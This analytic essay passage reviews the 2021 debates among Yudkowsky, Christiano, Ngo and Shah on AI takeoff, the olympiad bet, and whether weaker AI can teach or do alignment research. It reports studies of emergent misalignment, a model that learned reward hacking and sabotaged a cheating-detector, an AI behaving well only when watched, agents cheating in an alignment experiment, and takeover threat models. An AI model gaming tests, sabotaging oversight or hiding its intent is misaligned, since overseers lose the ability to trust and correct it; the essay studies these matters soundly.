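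### Christiano's case for gradual progress

On 14 September Yudkowsky wrote a long, exasperated commentary on Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds", and the two then argued until after midnight. MIRI published the transcript on 22 November 2021.

Christiano had predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of

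$$2^{1/4} - 1 \approx 0.19,$$

or 19 percent, when 3 percent was normal. People would therefore live through several astonishing years before anything faster happened. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5 percent until everyone fell over dead.

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful. He expected models to become more useful fairly smoothly with each doubling in scale or year of research, and he thought existing methods were on that path. He thought sudden jumps happen mostly where few people have tried hard, and that AlphaGo was an example because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had been setting the records. He expected companies to invest trillions in AI before it became dangerous, which would leave few easy gains for a newcomer.

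"Gradual" is a slightly misleading name for this view. Suppose AI makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast. Christiano thought that the next doubling in speed might take six months and the one after that three. If the pattern continued, all the later doublings would fit into

$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + \dots = 12 \text{ months.}$$

He was predicting a period of warning, and it might not be a long one.

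Yudkowsky objected that small differences between systems can have enormous effects. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as people, but people have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have not got any part of the way there. He also gave the example of a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons releases the next. If a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons and each one leads to 0.999 new ones on average, about one is left after 7,000 generations. If each leads to 1.001, there are about 1.1 million. An engineer who had seen only a pile with the lower rate might not expect a 0.2 percent increase to matter much.

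Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for building things, whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful. If general ability is worth having, they will accept a crude and expensive version of it early. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still proves that a modest change in design can bring ability in many areas at once. It does, but it doesn't show that AI developers will make such a change all at once, with no useful product halfway.

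Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to turn their disagreement into bets. Yudkowsky thought that regulation would stop early AI from earning much even if it worked well, so a lack of valuable early products would not count against him. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could not win some of the proposed bets until the world was ending. He also said that Yudkowsky would have to say beforehand what he expected if he wanted credit when events surprised other people. This complaint was fair, given how little the protein forecast had ruled out.

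Some of what they said that night can still be tested. Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, would start at under $10 million a year and then double annually, which gives less than $320 million after five years. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. Coding assistants were earning more than Christiano's figure by 2025, but they had improved through many successive versions, as he had expected. He also predicted that the chip maker Nvidia would lose its large markup and fall behind other companies that benefited from AI. Instead, Nvidia became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Christiano did better on total investment. Yudkowsky said that spending in the trillions sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, and companies have since moved a long way towards that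 level.

These forecasts mostly test who understood the technology business. How smoothly ability grows matters more to the case for theory, because smooth growth gives researchers more chances to learn from weaker systems. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). It had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. METR later cut its recent values by up to 20 percent, which makes little difference to a sixtyfold rise.

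A steep curve with no single enormous jump looks more like Christiano's forecast than Yudkowsky's. But Yudkowsky had said that people could always find a smooth history behind the final system, and he expected the jump to come at a threshold that AI had not yet crossed. The data are consistent with his view, mainly because he predicted so little about the years before that threshold.

### The olympiad bet

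Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on one numerical test. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In November 2021 a commenter told Yudkowsky that forecasters on the site Metaculus gave AI about an 8 percent chance of meeting a well-known challenge to win gold at the Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky immediately doubled that estimate and asked what Christiano thought.

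Christiano published the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would earn a gold-medal score at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, under the challenge's conditions, including the time limits. Yudkowsky had first put the probability at "at least 16%", and after an exchange of emails Christiano treated this as exactly 16%.

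| Event, in any olympiad from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | Yes, in 2025 |
| An AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | No figure given | No |

Christiano's rule was to treat Problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, he used Problem 3 instead.

They were betting credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given the true outcome twice the probability that Christiano gave it. If none did, Christiano would have been slightly closer:

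$$\log_2 \frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1, \qquad \log_2 \frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13.$$

Someone who trusted Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views equally beforehand would trust Yudkowsky's twice as much as Christiano's after a gold medal, or Christiano's about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky's without one. Christiano added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so changing one's mind very little would also be reasonable.

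He also said in advance that, if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40, and of a sudden takeoff from 30 percent to perhaps 50. But he did not expect to learn much from the bet about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving. He also thought the bet had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence.

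In 2024 systems from Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result. Christiano had said that he would not change any of these probabilities for a silver. The systems also exceeded the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours for three problems. According to an announcement quoted in *AI achieves silver medal standard*, they solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others. They solved Problem 6 but not Problem 3, which counted as the hardest that year under Christiano's rule because it was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra.

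Before the 2025 International Math Olympiad, some traders on a prediction market thought that an AI built after the contest could still win the bet if it had not seen the problems. In the discussion on Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said that by then he would judge the bet only by the 2025 olympiad, and that only an AI built before it would count.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced a score of 35, exactly the gold threshold that year. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both models solved the first five problems and neither solved Problem 6, which counted as the hardest under the rule because it was combinatorics. The olympiad's graders marked Google's answers. OpenAI asked three former medallists to mark its model's proofs and counted a score only when all three agreed. According to a comment below Christiano's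 post, he confirmed the result and the market paid out.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with students' scores unless the companies had disclosed their methods beforehand. A team that cannot always reach bronze might reliably win gold if its leader could rewrite the problems or submit the best of six attempts at each. This makes the two models harder to rank against each other or against students, though most people would still score close to zero with the same help.

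The medal may also have been easy to win. The third problem of 2025 was unusually approachable, and more than 15 percent of the human contestants solved it. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that all five solved problems were significantly easier than the hardest one DeepMind's system had solved the year before, and that the sixth was significantly harder. Christiano had thought AI was twice as likely to win gold as to solve the hardest problem, partly because a lucky set of questions could produce a medal. By 2026 AI had done much harder mathematics than this, so the unsolved problem is weak evidence of what AI can't do now.

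Yudkowsky won the bet and deserves his one bit, but he had also thought a gold medal unlikely, putting the probability against it at 84 percent. Many of the people closest to the work had thought so too. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that when he joined the company he had considered a gold in 2025 "really unlikely". The outcome is evidence that AI was arriving sooner than most forecasters thought. It is almost no evidence about whether anybody needs a theory of reasoning before building AI, because a gold in 2023 or 2028 would have been equally compatible with either answer.

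### Models that think for hours

How the models won is better evidence about the 2021 disagreement than the medal itself. DeepMind's 2024 entry was a specialised system that wrote proofs in a formal language, whereas the 2025 winners were language models that wrote them in ordinary language. In the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Wei said OpenAI's model had worked without tools or internet access, in two sessions of four and a half hours. He credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing power while answering. His colleague Noam Brown said o1, an earlier OpenAI model, had thought for seconds, while this one thought for hours. Google had trained its model to explore several possible solutions in parallel, and had given it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints.

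So language models acquired the property that Yudkowsky had said GPT-3 lacked. They can now do better on a hard problem by using more computing power, as MuZero does when it searches further. He was right that this would be important and that enlarging the network would not be the only source of progress. But the new models are direct descendants of GPT-3. Developers kept the network that predicts text and trained it further with rewards, without having to replace it with a game-playing program that searches through a model of its world. The network searches largely by writing out ideas and rejecting some of them.

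Christiano can claim much of this too, since developers were improving a technology that already existed in 2021. But Brown described the work as a small team's use of a research idea that few people had believed in, which sounds less like the steady scaling Christiano had in mind. Wei placed the work on a trend from school problems that take a top student six seconds to olympiad problems that take about 100 minutes. One mathematician quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* thought that AI was due to solve problems of this length, judging by METR's curve, so progress can be roughly on trend even when a particular event surprises nearly everyone who forecast it.

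Ngo's reading of GPT-3 has held up in one respect. For several years people had language models that could explain a great deal of science but did very little on their own initiative, which he had hoped was possible. That changed because companies wanted AI that could finish long jobs and used reinforcement learning to train the same kind of model to do them. Yudkowsky had expected the combination of skill and goal pursuit to come from the nature of hard problems, but a good part of it came from customer demand. This may not be much comfort to anyone worried about the result, but it does mean that people could have kept the two further apart if they had wanted to.

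### A recipe without a theory

The success of simple architectures bears most directly on the foundations-first case. Soares and Fallenstein had warned that people might build powerful AI from methods nobody properly understood. In 2021, Yudkowsky was surprised that this needed even less understanding than he had thought. Developers found a method that works better with more data and computing power, and they could use it without answering any question on MIRI's list.

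Engineers got this far without the theory, and a critic of MIRI could argue that they might also make AI safe without it. But their success with capabilities is weak evidence about safety, because they could measure whether their methods were working. When a model fails to solve an olympiad problem, its developers find out the same day. They have no comparable measure of whether it would behave well with far more power.

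Yudkowsky's change of mind about self-improvement weakens the case for one part of MIRI's old programme, the study of how an agent could trust a rewritten version of itself. If AI can pass human level because people give it more computing power, that problem is less urgent, and understanding how already trained networks work is more urgent.

Longer thinking also slightly changes the opacity problem that Soares described in 2018. A model that works through a problem in words leaves a readable record, though it may not show everything that influenced the answer. The record can also get harder to follow. Readers described Google's olympiad proofs as clear, but OpenAI's were in clipped, garbled English that one reader called impenetrable.

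## What weaker AI systems can teach, and whether they can do the research

The models that reached the olympiad gold threshold in 2025 could do impressive work but could not take over anything, so they are good subjects for experiments. If such experiments show what behavior to expect from much more capable AI, researchers need less theory in advance. If models like these can also do alignment research, they might develop the missing theory. MIRI had doubts about both hopes before 2018, and Yudkowsky argued against both in 2021.

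### What a clean test record shows

Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 that good behaviour in test settings is not enough, because someone also has to check that the system will go on working as intended in use. A little statistics shows why. Suppose an AI passes 3,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were one in a thousand, the chance of such a clean record would be

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05,$$

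so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that. But the calculation assumes that the AI will later meet the same kinds of situation as in the tests. If no test gave it a real opportunity to disable its overseers, 3,000 passes say very little about what it would do with one.

In "Context disaster", an article for Arbital, Yudkowsky explained why he expected this problem to get worse as an AI becomes more capable. A weak AI may behave well because it has not thought of harmful options or cannot carry them out. Once it is more capable, it may behave well because it knows that people are watching.

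MIRI still backed practical work. In 2018, Soares was recruiting engineers to look for new theoretical foundations and to experiment with alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had previously put into computational environments. MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language that suits people who like to reason about programs mathematically. Soares wanted theory to guide the experiments rather than be replaced by them. MIRI kept the results private, so outsiders can't tell what it learned.

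### A patch and the skill beneath it

Yudkowsky used his example of an AI trained to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 in special contexts to explain why an AI trained not to manipulate people might still manipulate them once it became more capable. He argued that people can give that training only while the AI is too weak to fool them. If the training later fails, they can't label the bad output and retrain it, because the first serious failure would kill them.

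This is where he departs from ordinary engineering. Most software has exceptions that break in new conditions, and programmers fix them after someone complains.

Yudkowsky thought stubborn exceptions were possible. In the first of his logged conversations with Ngo, he said that with his imagined textbook from the future, you could write a superintelligence that really believed 2 + 2 = 5. But his claim was about what people would get from the methods they had.

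Shah questioned this more closely than anyone else. In a November 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, he gave the hypothetical example of an AI that drafts replies to tweets and emails and is trained on users' judgments of whether the replies are good. Yudkowsky called this training on "weak-safe" domains. He thought that the work needed to save the world would be completely different, and that nobody could train an AI on that work directly. Trainers can't have an AI build a billion nanosystems and then give low ratings to the ones that wiped out humanity. Even if the trainers survived, they might have no good examples to reward, or no way to tell the good ones from the bad.

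Shah agreed that nothing guaranteed good behaviour outside the training domain, but he saw no strong reason to expect bad behaviour either. He borrowed Yudkowsky's own comparison, arguing that nobody would believe a robot trained only on blue cars must be bad at driving red ones, and asked why a disposition to help people would not also extend beyond the training data. Yudkowsky answered that he expected the skill to carry over and the corrigibility to fail, and he referred Shah to the failed shutdown designs.

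Soares's more specific reason was that every training problem reinforces the general habits of thought that bring success, but the problems don't contain the values people want the AI to have. Shah replied that internet text contains a lot of human values, and that training an AI on people's judgements is not far from training it on values. Both sides accepted that an AI can carry something over from easy cases to hard ones. They disagreed about whether that would include values, and neither had measurements.

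Shah then suggested that they might be disagreeing about the phrase "on the first try". He accepted that if people fail to align the first superintelligence they can't control, they die, but he mostly rejected the idea that work on controllable systems teaches people almost nothing about that situation. Yudkowsky rejected it too, saying that early failures do teach something. He gave the example of the Dartmouth summer project on AI, planned in 1955. When its organisers failed to produce thinking machines in a few months, they learned that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but not how to build AGI in 1957.

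This is a significant concession, because AI researchers did eventually learn from decades of failures. The Dartmouth example is therefore a good argument that alignment researchers will run short of time, but not that experiments are uninformative.

### Published papers and closed projects

Yudkowsky had a low opinion of most published alignment research, partly because, he said, he learned nothing from the papers that he could not have said before anyone wrote them. He respected Olah's work but thought it would leave people admiring "this interesting visualized pattern" in layer 47 of a network when they needed to know whether the network was plotting to kill them.

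Yet in the same chat Yudkowsky said he had a few "stupid ideas" to try in machine learning, if he could run sizeable projects with people he trusted and without publishing. He suggested working with five particular people at Anthropic, isolated from the rest of the company. He also wanted DeepMind to let researchers work in small, separate groups, keep their discoveries from most colleagues, and still earn promotions.

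He wanted secrecy because he thought publication shortened the time left before AGI. Researchers gain more status as they go from keeping a result internal to demonstrating it publicly, publishing a paper, releasing the code and finally releasing the trained model, but each step also helps others catch up. If a lab keeps publishing until its system is obviously about to become AGI, competitors will already have nearly everything they need.

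The complaint and the wish are compatible because he objected to experiments with predictable results, and to results that help people build AGI sooner, but not to experiments as such. He also expected little from his own experiments. He told Shah that if somebody could test 60 of his ideas for making networks easier to read, and the usual 5 percent worked, that would give three working ideas, which he did not think would be enough to save anyone.

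But the two positions together make Yudkowsky's claims hard to check. He didn't publish predictions for particular papers before reading them, and a result can easily seem obvious afterwards. If he had run his closed projects, outsiders could not have compared the results with the published ones he dismissed.

Yudkowsky did name one public experiment that might teach people something. Redwood Research, then a new alignment group, wanted to train a model to avoid writing stories in which someone gets hurt. In the Shah and Yudkowsky log, he hoped that if Redwood then varied the stories enough, people could see what the model had learned in place of "nonviolence". *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, describes how they trained a filter for such stories and then trained it further on cases that had fooled it. After the further training,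 people using a software tool to fool the filter needed 26 minutes per success instead of 13. That they could still fool it fits Yudkowsky's expectation that the learned rule would differ from the intended one. The improvement is also the kind of progress on a small problem that he thought would come too slowly.

### Raising the threshold

Shah thought many partial measures, such as having an AI state its plans without carrying them out, raise the level of intelligence at which the alignment problem becomes fatal. He did not need any safeguard to work for arbitrarily capable AI.

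Suppose an AI needs 60 points of capability to perform a pivotal act, but becomes lethal at 50 without safeguards. Anyone who builds an AI capable of the act without safeguards would then die. If safeguards raise the lethal level to 70, there is a usable range from 60 to 70, even if all of them would fail at 80. Shah thought there was a real chance of this. He also expected AI to progress through rules of thumb that become less and less shallow, and thought that Yudkowsky expected a sharper change when real planning begins. If Shah is right, people will see many systems just below any given level and can find out where the safeguards start to fail.

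Yudkowsky thought that the level at which a system becomes useful enough and the level at which it becomes dangerous could not move far apart, because the same powerful thinking does the useful work and creates the danger. He said that asking for a system weak enough to be safe that could still do a world-saving task was asking for "nonwet water". The analogy doesn't settle the matter, because the two levels are not the same by definition, and people could measure on weaker systems how far a safeguard can separate them. But those results might not carry over to stronger systems.

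### How narrow training spreads

Researchers have since tested this on real models, and the results do not fully match either side's view. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, the model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the code alone did not cause it.

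Yudkowsky can cite this as a case of training that instils something the trainers did not intend. But the narrow lesson changed the model's behaviour almost everywhere, which seems unlike his arithmetic example, where a narrow lesson stays narrow and the general ability grows past it. Optimists can reasonably hope that good lessons spread too. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found some support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), where a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in a misaligned model.

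An Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), comes closer to the dispute about weak-safe domains. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also started doing harmful things that nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to help write a program to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

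The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, in which people reward good answers in conversations. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own. Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of failure for lessons learned in one domain and needed in another, although he had in mind a far larger gap than the one between a conversation and a programming job.

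The same study also supports Shah's position. MacDiarmid and colleagues found both the fault and a remedy in a model that was too weak to hurt them. When the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but it mostly did not develop other kinds of misbehaviour. Few people would have thought of this remedy from theory alone. Nobody knows whether it would work on an AI that understood why its trainers had written those instructions.

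The verdict on what weaker systems can teach is *same conclusion with a new reason*. MIRI always held that a good record in tests would not make a powerful AI trustworthy. In its older texts, it mostly explained this by the options a stronger AI would have. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Soares added that training instils skills more deeply than restraint. The experiments make that a reasonable worry, but they also show that restraint and its absence can both spread further than that argument implies.

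### An AI that melts all the GPUs

Ngo wanted AI to help with alignment research as well as serve as an experimental subject. On 5 September 2021, he suggested a pivotal act for his discussion with Yudkowsky: using AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. He expected AI to become very good at understanding the world before it became good at seeking power, so people could get its help with alignment in between.

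Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act was an AI designing tiny machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He used it to show how powerful a pivotal act would have to be, and to discuss such acts without naming the one he had in mind, which he said was just as politically unacceptable. He did not plan to melt GPUs and did not think this was the easiest pivotal act to align an AI to perform.

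Yudkowsky thought that alignment research was more dangerous for an AI to do than designing tiny machines. An AI that designs tiny machines has to know a great deal about chemistry and engineering, but its makers can try to keep it from thinking about anything else. He guessed that the first workable alignment method, if there ever was one, would be 98 percent "don't think about all these topics". An AI that solves alignment has to think about exactly those topics. It has to write code for other AI systems and model human psychology in great detail, and it would need the same abilities to build a successor with its own goals or to deceive the people in charge.

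Yudkowsky added that the only decisive thing an AI only slightly smarter than people could do was build a friendly AI, and that any AI you could trust with that job would already have to be fully aligned. He called this a "full-blown chicken-and-egg" problem.

That argument is convincing when people ask an AI to solve the whole problem and have to take its answer on trust. It is weaker against Ngo's idea of many systems that each speed up part of the work. Yudkowsky himself thought that an AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, though he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He guessed that less than five years would separate AI of roughly human ability from AI that anyone could make lethal by adding computing power. A few years with such helpers might be worth a lot if people can tell good alignment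 research from bad.

Ngo also thought that talk of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default", because it assumes that one dramatic act has to save everyone. He suggested two milder acts. AI could help the United States and China monitor AGI projects closely enough to work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead, or it could demonstrate the danger in ways that would frighten leaders into slowing progress. He predicted that Yudkowsky would find these insufficient.

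### Bounded tasks

In his notes of 25 September, Ngo attributed most of his probability of catastrophe to AI trained by open-ended reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to succeed over long periods in a rich environment. He was less worried about training on separate tasks with a definite end. He expected open-ended training to come much later, because real-world feedback is slow and rich artificial environments are hard to build, and he expected AI trained on tasks to have changed the situation by then.

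Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed on part of this in the comments. Yudkowsky accepted a version of the claim that task-based training is safer, but he thought all the safety came from the tasks being bounded. For example, an AI that has to finish a translation by noon has little use for a plan that takes a year. He thought human feedback added almost no safety. He also denied that building training environments would hold developers back for long, because setting a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it.

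A participant in the September chat had a similar plan. People would design powerful technology the slow way, as if AI did not exist, and use AI only to speed up steps they knew how to check. Yudkowsky compared this to strapping mechanical aids to a horse instead of building a car. He thought somebody would steal the code for the fast way and end the world with it while the slow way was still decades of ordinary research behind. That objection would not apply if governments could hold back the fast developers. But Yudkowsky also doubted that the sped-up work would accurately reproduce the slow work it copied.

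### Amplification

Christiano had a more ambitious proposal for building trustworthy help out of weaker parts, which he called iterated amplification. It works roughly like this:

1. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI assistant, each of which handles a smaller part.
2. Gradient descent trains a new assistant to give the same answers directly, without the slow teamwork. This step is called distillation.
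3. The person now works with copies of the new assistant and can answer harder questions.
4. The trainers repeat the process.

Christiano hoped that every assistant would be about as trustworthy as the person at the centre, because each one learns from a team under that person's control.

MIRI published Yudkowsky's objections in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He granted that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but argued that an exact copy is hard to get and that training a near copy with powerful methods might produce something with other properties as well. He also doubted that many short-lived helpers who pass notes to each other could learn what one person learns over years, or that a large system would be aligned just because its parts were.

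Small errors could matter a great deal. Suppose the first assistant is right 99 percent of the time, every question splits into five parts, one wrong part spoils the answer, and distillation copies the team perfectly. Then each new assistant's accuracy is the fifth power of the one before:

$$0.99 \rightarrow 0.95 \rightarrow 0.78 \rightarrow 0.28$$

The person can do better by asking three copies about each part and taking the majority answer. If the copies make mistakes independently, the first round's error rate per part falls from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent. But copies of one network tend to make the same mistakes, which a majority vote doesn't correct.

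In 2021 Yudkowsky repeated his 2018 objection to distillation, telling the participant with the slow plan that the fast answers would sometimes fail to match the slow process because gradient descent isn't perfect. But he now mostly argued that the method would be too weak to matter, whereas in 2018 he had mostly argued that it might not be safe. He told Shah that large text-trained networks would probably not learn to reason like smart engineers before some other kind of AI ended the world, and he told Ngo that amplification was unlikely to exist by then.

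Later developments have weakened that newer objection. In the Shah and Yudkowsky log, Shah proposed training by debate, in which two copies of an AI argue for different answers and a person rewards the more convincing one. Yudkowsky replied with a scenario in which people tinkered with successors of GPT-4 but never got them to write out reasoning that would design interesting new things. He acknowledged that fairly small changes to the architecture could make the forecast wrong. Developers have since trained text-based models to do olympiad mathematics by writing out their reasoning, so schemes that depend on written reasoning now have much better reasoning to use than he expected. That doesn't show that the reasoning would stay honest under the pressure of repeated training.

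### What "help with alignment" can mean

Yudkowsky complained to Shah that optimists describe helpful AI so vaguely that it can seem powerful at one moment and safe at the next. He said they picture recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but a hint to a mathematician when asked how safe it is. Shah responded with examples of how an AI could help. It could give readable names to the parts of a neural network, rewrite the network as an ordinary computer program, or search for inputs that make another AI misbehave, so that developers could correct the fault through training.

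Yudkowsky replied that "AIs helping us with alignment" could mean anything from an AI that hands over the textbook from the future, which would be powerful enough to save the world but would kill everyone, to one that helps with literature reviews, which would be safe but wouldn't matter much. He said that if literature reviews could save the world, people should already be spending $50 million on them. He put Shah's examples in between, as clever tricks for reading networks that researchers had always planned to try, and he didn't expect them to be enough. Better tools might show that an AI was planning to kill people without giving anyone a way to make it stop planning that.

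OpenAI tried something like Shah's first example in 2023. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by how well it let a model predict when the neuron would be active. GPT-4 did this work without endangering anybody, but the descriptions were not very good. Only about a thousand, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

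Yudkowsky's reply about better evidence leaves out the possibility that governments and rival companies might act if developers could show convincingly that a system was planning to kill people. Ngo had listed such a demonstration among his pivotal acts.

### AI researchers in 2026

By 2026 people could test Ngo's proposal directly. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic gave nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 an open research problem: how to train a strong model well using only the judgements of a weaker one. This is a small version of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The score was the share of the gap between the weak teacher and a fully trained strong model that a method recovers:

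$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model with correct answers} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right, the strong model gets 80 percent after training on correct answers, and a new method reaches 75 percent, the score is $15/20 = 0.75$.

Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days on the problem. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, about 800 hours of work in total. Their best method did less well on programming problems it had not been developed for, and it brought no clear improvement when Anthropic tried it on a larger model with the company's usual training system. Some of the copies tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to use that answer and ignore the teacher.

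Ngo and Shah can point out that AI did useful work on a real alignment problem, much faster than people, without causing a catastrophe. But the experiment depended on automatic scoring, which was possible because the researchers already had the correct answers. Yudkowsky had been talking about research where nobody has the answers and the AI doing it might want to mislead people. The cheating is a mild example of why that difference matters, since Anthropic caught it by having something to check the results against.

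In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research without such a score. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and the questions weren't chosen for their relevance to alignment. Still, the agents were better at engineering than at producing research that experts would accept, and alignment needs a lot of such research.

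So far, AI has been able to speed up parts of alignment research well before it could destroy the world, as Ngo expected. Yudkowsky claimed that such help would not be enough to matter until the AI was dangerous, and neither experiment tested that claim.

The verdict on handing the research to AI is *changed claim*. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein were willing to let early smarter-than-human systems do some of the design work if people first had good reason to trust them. By 2021 Yudkowsky ranked alignment research among the most dangerous jobs anyone could give an AI, more dangerous than designing machines to melt the world's GPUs. Both positions require trust beforehand, but Yudkowsky added a claim about the danger of the work itself, which he based on his general view of what difficult thinking requires.
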